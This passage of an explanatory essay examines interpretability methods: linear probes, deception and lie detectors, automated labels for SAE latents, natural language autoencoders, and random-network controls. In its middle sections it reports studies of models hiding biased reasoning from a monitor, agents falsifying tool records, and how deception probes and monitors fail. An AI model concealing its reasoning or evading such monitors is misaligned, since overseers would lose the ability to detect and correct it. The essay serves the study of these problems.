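| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also compared the two sets of labels and reached 99.5% accuracy with a linear probe for "mine" and "yours".

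The earlier example of two coordinates shows why the labels matter. Suppose one number is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when the two numbers are equal. If a model stores them along separate directions, a linear probe cannot read the disc's colour, but a nonlinear probe can by comparing the two numbers.

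Li and colleagues were right that the activations encode the board, and their linear result was correct for the colours. Their mistake was to conclude from it that the model does not represent the board linearly. Black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at the board, but the rules treat the two players alike, so a model can find legal moves for both with one procedure if it tracks which discs belong to the player to move. Nanda and colleagues describe the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". When they changed activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

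The measure that Pimentel and colleagues propose would not have revealed any of this, because both descriptions carry the same information. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine" or "yours" and back. The descriptions differ only in how easily a particular class of probe can extract them. Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on the researcher's choice of words as well as on the activations. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that tracks the square of the distance between two objects. It is a linear representation of the squared distance in Newton's law of gravitation but a nonlinear representation of distance.

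A researcher whose linear probe for deception fails could draw the same lesson and try other descriptions of the property. That is reasonable, but it becomes risky if she keeps only the description that scores best. The rules of Othello justified the new labels, and an error of 0.4% across 64 squares is unlikely to be luck. With a vaguer property and a few hundred prompts, she could find a description that succeeds by chance.

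### Is linear decodability guaranteed?

Linear probes succeed so often that some researchers have looked for a general reason. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of language models makes linear features necessary, because much of the communication between a model's parts passes through linear steps. For example, the model computes the score for each possible next token as a weighted sum of the entries in the final activation.

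Suppose a later part of the model multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and a fixed set of weights φ turns the result into a number that depends only on a feature's value. This number is φ · *Wh* = *w* · *h*, where *w* = *W*ᵀφ. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activations must therefore have the same component along *w*. The activations for "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would have the same component along the direction for France, however much they differed in other directions.

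The theorem assumes linear decodability, because it covers only features that the paper calls "communicable", which are defined as features that such weights can recover. In Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours" come close to meeting this definition and "black" and "white" don't, but a researcher would need a probe to find that out. The argument does guarantee something about the next token, since the model's output layer is a linear classifier. A property such as deception has no output weights of its own, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a direction for it.

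One of the paper's experiments is more informative because it could have failed. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. A network can therefore perform well without a linear representation if its output layer doesn't require one.

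That supports the idea that linear output layers encourage linear features, but language models also have nonlinear steps. An MLP layer can compare two stored numbers just as a nonlinear probe can, so a model could use a disc's colour without having a direction for it. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not extend to features that rely on nonlinear gating, such as those that determine which tokens a model attends to.

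They also predict that a word's own activation points along the direction of its feature. To test this, they used activations for country names to classify descriptions that didn't mention the country. With five countries, the best attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in Llama 3 8B got 83% right, against 20% for guessing. With six emotions, the best head in Llama 3 8B got 52%, and the best in GPT-2 Small got 17%, which is no better than guessing. Choosing the best-scoring head makes the method look more accurate than it is. The prediction seems to hold for some features and models but not in general.

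### Where labels for truth come from

Researchers can use a short program to work out the colour of every square on an Othello board, but no program can determine whether a model is lying. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define lying as stating something one believes to be false, and deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. To label an example correctly under these definitions, a researcher would have to know what the model believes or intends, and it is controversial whether models have beliefs or intentions.

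Azaria and Mitchell avoided the problem in 2023 by labelling statements as true or false and training a probe to tell them apart, which they described as extracting the model's "internal belief". Williams and colleagues summarise two objections from the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whose experiments showed that the probes often picked up features that correlated with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that information about truth isn't a belief unless the model uses it to guide its behaviour.

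Marks and Tegmark responded with more varied statements and with interventions that made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four criteria for belief and suggested that a model's representations could meet them to different degrees. By these criteria, a probe's accuracy can provide only part of the evidence for belief.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues probed for deception rather than truth. They trained one probe to distinguish an instruction to be honest from an instruction to be dishonest, with the same true statement after each. They trained another on role-play scenarios in which a character either told the truth or deceived someone. For a third, they asked the model "Are you being deceptive?" and subtracted the activation for "No" from the activation for "Yes".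 They found that this direction worked better when reversed, with the "No" end counted as deceptive.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) retested these probes and several others in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. All the probes were linear, and they differed mainly in their training examples. The researchers collected answers from three models answering both as ordinary assistants and in 15 roles whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always rates the false answer as more truthful.

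At first, most of the probes did well. But all the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and all the false ones from a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same role instruction. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The results for Llama 3.3 70B include the three probes from 2025, in the first three rows, and a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed, in the last:

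| What the training labels separated | Different instructions | Same role instruction | Correct answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters who told the truth or deceived | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "No" or "Yes" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| True or false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
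| Answers that repeated or contradicted the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statements, some after an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 means that the probe separated the answers almost perfectly but put the false ones on the "true" side. It had probably learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions, since models normally comply when they tell the truth. As in Othello, the probe class stayed the same and the result depended on what the labels distinguished. A control task with random labels would probably not have caught the problem, because following instructions is a real regularity that a probe doesn't have to memorise.

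The new probe's perfect score on the format test is unsurprising because its training examples included true answers that disobeyed an instruction. Its 0.976 on the role test is better evidence, since its training data did not include those roles, but truth conflicts with obedience in that test too, so it is not a wholly separate check. Passing the known tests also does not guarantee that a probe will pass others. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, a probe trained on the follow-up question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly when truth conflicted with formatting, with the likelihood of the answer or with a character's private belief. It scored only 0.171 on the role test, so it must have responded to some other property.

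### What counts as an example of deception

Better training examples help only if researchers can tell which examples are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers usually can't. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is being strategic in this sense, because he acts on a view of what his opponent will think. Much misleading behaviour is simpler. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything, and a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet only because whining has got it into the garden before.

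Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have been planning to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. The summaries look the same either way, so a researcher can't call them strategic deception without further experiments. For example, she could change what the model is told about the monitor and see whether its wording changes.

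Role-play raises a similar problem. Researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario, but a model that plays a liar may simply be following instructions. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer might be sincere. When a model playing a flat-earther says the earth is flat, it is lying by the assistant's usual beliefs but answering honestly by the character's. Von Klinski and colleagues used the assistant's beliefs as the standard because users receive the same misinformation either way. Using the character's beliefs would change every score in the role tests to 1 minus its current value, so some of the lowest-scoring detectors would rank highest.

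Smith and colleagues consider whether researchers could avoid questions about intent by detecting only statements that a model believes to be false. They expect this to help but not to solve the problem, because researchers would still have to establish what the model believes. To establish this, Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under the ordinary assistant instruction and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. This standard is sensible, but it defines belief by the model's answers when nothing prompts it to lie. Success on these examples can't show that a probe would detect a belief the model never states.

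Labels based on behaviour can also make it unclear which model's internal state a probe measures. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that falsified or concealed things while using software tools. Its probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on records from Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those records. The result shows that a second model's activations can reveal falsification in a transcript, which is useful for auditing, but it provides no direct evidence about what Gemini represented when it acted. With the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

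## Labels: how a finding is put into words

A researcher who trains a probe has to choose her labels before training, because she uses them to sort her examples. With a neuron or an SAE latent, she starts with a direction and a record of how strongly it activates, and someone must then decide what to call it. A large SAE can have a million latents, so researchers usually leave the naming to language models.

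### Automated labelling

The standard procedure comes from the 2023 OpenAI project that found so few neurons interpretable. A researcher runs the model on a large corpus of text and records how strongly the neuron or latent responds to each token. She gives the passages with the strongest responses to a language model, the explainer, which proposes a short description as the label. A second language model, the judge, uses this label to predict where the neuron or latent will be active in new passages. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

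The choice of corpus can change the label completely. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in the last layer of BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have found a convincing label and had no reason to doubt it.

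"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across four corpora. This is partly because each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from corpus to corpus. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often share a theme. The units were coordinates of a layer's output rather than MLP neurons, so the result is little evidence about whether MLP neurons have stable meanings, but it is a good reason to distrust any label based on one kind of text.

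Using a mixed corpus reduces the risk of mislabeling a neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token, using prompts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Its prompt sets drew on at least two of these datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its highest activations occurred in only one kind of text.

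The researcher also sets the minimum strength of the activations shown to the explainer. A latent that responds strongly to exam papers and weakly to any numbered list might be labelled "exams" with a high threshold and "numbered lists" with a low one. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron was active, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. This supports a high threshold, as long as readers don't apply the label to weak activations.

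Different explainers can also give the same latent different labels. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such labels, lists two for one latent in GPT-2, both made by the same method. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "proper names, specifically the name 'John'", and GPT-4o mini wrote "occurrences of the name 'John'". These are close, but Neuronpedia's two labels for a latent in Llama 3.1 8B differ more. One is "John". The other, from a different method and model, includes variants such as "Johnson" but only in lists of names. The latent should respond to a letter beginning "Dear John" if the first label is right, but not if the second is.

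People also differ in how many patterns they record. One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions. They looked at different sets of directions, which may explain some of the difference.

### What the score measures

The simplest scoring rule has the judge predict whether the latent is active at all. Zhang and Wang show how this can fail with the example of a latent that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. If occurrences are independent, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 tokens contains neither is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A judge given the label "Socrates" would then get every prediction right, but so would a judge given an unrelated label such as "Napoleon".

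Researchers can avoid this by making sure that some test passages activate the latent, but they still have to choose the other passages. For example, Tigges and colleagues' descriptions reached 95% accuracy when the other passages were random text. A judge who knew only that a neuron was related to chemistry could also do well on that test, but would probably do worse if the other passages were about physics.

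The average score for an SAE's labels can be high even when the labels for the latents that contribute most are misleading, because good labels for thousands of minor latents can raise the average. Zhang and Wang found that in the median SAE they examined, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The latents that contributed most also tended to be less interpretable.

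Tigges and colleagues also used two harder tests. In one, a language model simulated a neuron's activations token by token from its description. For strong activations, the simulation reversed 73% of the reversible damage from switching off the neuron. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A label that captured only a quirk of the corpus would be unlikely to pass the second test.

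A description can predict activations well because it names something that usually accompanies the real cause. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged this problem. Such a label may fail when the texts change.

### Texts that a latent misses

As absorption shows, a latent can miss inputs that its label covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests how often a latent responds to new text that resembles its known examples. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini fifteen passages that activated the latent and asked for ten more of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it.

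They left labels out of the process so that a bad label could not make a latent look insensitive. In early trials with labels, the new passages activated the latents less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

Most latents did well in a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents. But among 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the passages caused these failures, human raters compared some of the passages that hadn't activated a latent with that latent's real examples. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the latent.

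Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. This fits the finding that absorption is more common in larger SAEs. The true figures may be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped responding when passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

Poor sensitivity matters most when a researcher uses a latent as a monitor. Suppose half of all prompts are tests, and latent 8,102, labeled "the user is testing me", activates on half of those tests and on nothing else. If the latent is inactive, the probability that the prompt is a test falls only from 50% to 33%.

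### What a neuron responds to and what it does

Automated labels usually describe what activates a neuron or latent, which can leave out what it does. For example, Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron makes that name more likely in two unrelated contexts. Its automated description comes from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which labels every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By automated measures, these descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. But this one covers only when the neuron is active, so it could be fully accurate without mentioning John.

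To label the neuron's effect, a researcher has to look at the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that this neuron contributes only when its activation is negative, which reverses the vector. A researcher who ignored the activation's sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), published in May 2026, describe one activation at a time, so they don't need a list of top passages. Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the model under study.

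The first part, the verbaliser, receives a prompt to describe a vector. Researchers insert the activation into this prompt where an ordinary token's vector would go, and the verbaliser writes four or five short snippets. The second part, the reconstructor, has no layers beyond the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation *h*.

Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that lead to accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

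1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The fraction is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average, and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, they first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting from its earlier style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two parts were probably not using a private code.

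The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tests can show that an NLA is improving but not that it reveals anything beyond the text.

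An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is stronger evidence because the researchers could have searched for such examples and found none.

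The descriptions also contained many false statements. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking them by other methods.

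### What reconstruction checks

Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to recover an activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test without being true. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, deleting the second or replacing it with a false explanation would hardly change the reconstruction score.

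Changing the words can change the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that training rewards words for moving the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not they are true. There is some evidence for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing individual true statements about the input text did more harm than removing false ones. But removing false statements related to the text's topic did more harm than removing unrelated ones, so even false statements can help. The rate of false statements also stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved.

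*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a publicly released natural language autoencoder (NLA) by checking which of two descriptions its reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the real activation. The correct description came closer than a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a version of itself with one false statement only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The test treated the NLA's own descriptions as correct, so some of these comparisons may have been between two false statements. All the deliberately false statements concerned the conversation, which people can check. Nobody has run the same test on statements about what a model plans or believes.

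Descriptions can even become less useful as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them at intervals. They checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method when the model solved a maths problem without writing out its working, and whether the descriptions revealed when a book was written. Scores on both tests rose early and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving.

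Bazzani and Mossing then added a short final phase of training that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, whereas applying the same reward throughout training had made them vague. The results also depended on the layer. In six models trained to keep a word secret, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on.

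### Whose concepts appear in the text

Because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, it should be well placed to interpret the target's activations. But it is also a complete language model, so if an activation encoded only that a text was about Korean history, the verbaliser could add the name of a king from its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser may infer more than the activation contains, and that they cannot trace a phrase back to a particular part of the activation.

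Bazzani and Mossing's most impressive result is open to the same doubt. They found that Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself, and they take this as a sign that the activations contain knowledge the model does not report when asked. But the activations might encode only features of the writer's style, from which the verbaliser inferred the language.

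Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a model trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. Its NLA sometimes named the study, although the NLA's training text never mentioned it. The verbaliser began as a copy of that model, so the name could have come from either the verbaliser's weights or the activation.

Researchers could test this with a verbaliser that had never learned the concept. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained for one model also works on versions of that model given light additional training, with little loss in variance explained. If the original model's verbaliser named something only the new version had learned, the description would probably have come from the activation. Failure to name it would be inconclusive, because the verbaliser might lack the words.

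Claude's summaries are another possible source of concepts. Opus 4.5 wrote them from the text alone, when prompted to say what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text ended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries persisted through later training, so a description that refers to what the model expects next may be following the form of those summaries.

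### What "deception feature" adds

Suppose the passages that most strongly activate a latent describe people hiding letters, money and affairs. One researcher writes that it "fires on text about concealment", and another calls it a "deception feature". Both labels fit the passages, and a judge might score them equally. But concealment and deception are different, since a company can keep a recipe secret without deceiving anyone, and a flatterer can deceive without hiding anything. The second label also commits the researcher to more theory than the first, just as diagnosing measles takes more theory than reporting red spots.

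| Wording | What the researcher claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Was active on these 20 passages about concealment" | A result she has measured | A repeat run gives different activations |
| "Fires on text about concealment" | The pattern extends to new passages | The latent is inactive on similar new passages |
| "Represents concealment" | The model uses the latent as information about concealment | Changing the latent does not affect how the model handles concealment |
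| "Deception feature", said of the model's own conduct | The latent tracks the model's attempts to mislead | The latent is as active when the model accurately summarises a spy novel as when it misleads a user |

Automated labelling can directly support only the first two rows, because the judge predicts activations on passages of text. The last row also assumes that the model can intend to mislead someone, which no passage in the corpus can establish.

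Researchers take a similar step when they interpret NLA descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA reveals that a model knows it has made something up. They treated phrases such as "mock license records" as signs of this knowledge. But that phrase would also fit a model that represented the records as placeholder data without representing whether anyone would be misled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to grade descriptions for evaluation awareness. Their rule counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to the SWE-bench programming problems, as awareness, but not "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time, so the grader applied the rule reliably. However, a model could recognise the format of a well-known problem set without suspecting that it was being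 tested.

The researchers counted a whole transcript as aware if any of 50 sampled descriptions met the rule. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly counted, the method would mislabel 22% of transcripts as aware. The real error rate seems to be much lower, since the method labelled few ordinary conversations as aware. But the percentage of "aware" transcripts depends on how many tokens the researchers sample, and they call their rule arbitrary.

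The paper claims to show only that its measure moves in the same direction as the model's belief that it is being tested. Yet its summary refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic's announcement has a heading about what Claude "thinks but doesn't say".

A reader who doubts the label "deception feature" can go back to the 20 passages and settle for "concealment", much as Priestley and Lavoisier could agree on the water level. This is harder with an NLA, which describes a single activation that nobody can read directly. The reader can therefore check the description's claims about the text but not its claims about the model's beliefs.

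## Controls: untrained networks and random dictionaries

When nobody can check a method's individual results, researchers can still test it on a case where there is nothing to find. The physicist James Chadwick did this in the 1920s, during a dispute between laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna. According to the historian Rentetzi, Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge had concluded that some light elements, such as silicon, do not break up when alpha particles hit them, but Hans Pettersson and Gerhard Kirsch in Vienna reported that these elements did emit particles. Observers counted such particles by watching a screen for the tiny flashes they made on impact.

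Chadwick went to Vienna and had Pettersson's assistants watch the screen. Without telling them, he alternated between the normal set-up and one in which no particle could reach the screen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Chadwick remembered the details differently in *Interview of James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969). He said the assistants normally knew the experimental conditions, and that their counts matched Cambridge's when he withheld this information. He believed they had honestly seen what they expected to see.

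To weigh a result by Bayes' rule, a researcher has to know how likely it would be if her hypothesis were false. She usually has to guess this, but Chadwick made the hypothesis false by blocking the screen, so he could count how often the result still appeared.

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. In 10,000 tests with a 5% false positive rate, about 500 will look significant even if there is no real effect.

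*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI research. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network, can look plausible even when the network's weights have been randomised. Probes have extracted linguistic information from randomised networks, and some searches for causal explanations have succeeded on them too. The paper adds a small demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT, which cannot have learned what a favourable film review is. Several components of its activations still correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of 300 sentences from reviews. Correcting for multiple tests would probably make these correlations non-significant, but it would not explain why a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

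### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each model. The first version had the model's weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was randomised the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

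A further control used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so the activations had no consistent relation to the text.

A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

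Many latents in the randomised networks responded to a single word, such as "tasks" or "small". One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automated label described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the label might think the network had a concept of power, although all its weights were random.

### Why a positive result can be correct

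A defender of SAEs can reply that the latent for "tasks" is not a mistake. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of *D* are their directions. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* outputs *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which contains the same features at the same strengths, but along new directions. An SAE that finds these features has correctly described the activations.

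Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and their noise control supports it. If any pattern at all earned a high score, noise would have scored high too. The score apparently measures whether a latent's activity follows the text, which is enough to support the claim that a latent "fires on the word 'tasks'" but not the claim that the model learned anything about tasks. However, some of the sparsity that SAEs find could come from the architecture rather than the input, because untrained networks seemed to make even unstructured inputs look sparser in experiments on artificial data.

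To look for what training adds, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *i*. A latent that responds to one token has *H* = 0, and one that responds equally to eight has *H* = 3 bits. In the trained models, *H* rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise.

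A high score is not enough to show that a latent reflects something the model learned, because the noise control had high scores throughout. But the trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well. These are better candidates for something learned than latents that only have a high score.

The result may also depend on the data. Another team found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that words often correspond directly to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be directly visible in the input. Comparison with a random network is therefore a harder test to pass for word-like features than for properties a model has to work out.

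### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another they trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. In a third they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine which inputs activate each latent.

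They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several tests. One test picks the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies examples, where guessing would score 0.5. Another copies latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Its score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others. These are the results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

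| SAE | Variance explained | Classifying with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' study matches trained SAEs on every test, although they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline figures for classification and editing come from different rows of the results table. Across all settings, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, classified significantly better in 21 and edited significantly better in 20.

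The editing scores also need careful interpretation because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, failing completely at one half of the task and succeeding completely at the other. At the two other layers tested, the baselines came close to the trained SAEs, but the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than changing nothing.

The baseline with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with a learned feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. So editing does seem fairly insensitive to the exact directions, and a good editing score is weak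 evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions.

With the decoder kept near random directions, automated labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The scores were close because the labels describe which inputs activate a latent, and this baseline still trained the encoder, which determines those activations. With the encoder frozen, which is a stricter test of labels, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

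Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the TopK design recovered 43%. A researcher looking only at variance explained would not have known that most features were missing, or that the designs differed so much.

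Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. A score that barely separates trained SAEs from random baselines cannot show that a dictionary is correct, but some findings about individual latents never relied on such a score. For example, when Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for "short", the result could have contradicted their claim whatever the dictionary's average score.

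### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation like any other quantity inferred from limited data. Researchers who report what a network represents should say how far off they might be, as they would for a measured melting point, and name the alternative that the evidence rules out.

Under the proposal, a researcher states which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation she will consider and how she measures error. The error of an explanation *e* is then

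*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. For a linear probe, each question asks for the label of one activation, the candidates are all linear classifiers, and *D* is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. If even the best candidate has a large error, she has considered the wrong kind of explanation. If several candidates do equally well, she should report all of them. She should also show how much the result varies with the data, the seed and her other choices.

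To test the explanation against a stated alternative, she applies the same method to *B* randomised versions of the network and counts the number *k* on which it scores at least as well as on the real one. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 randomised networks does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 networks can be enough for *p* to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

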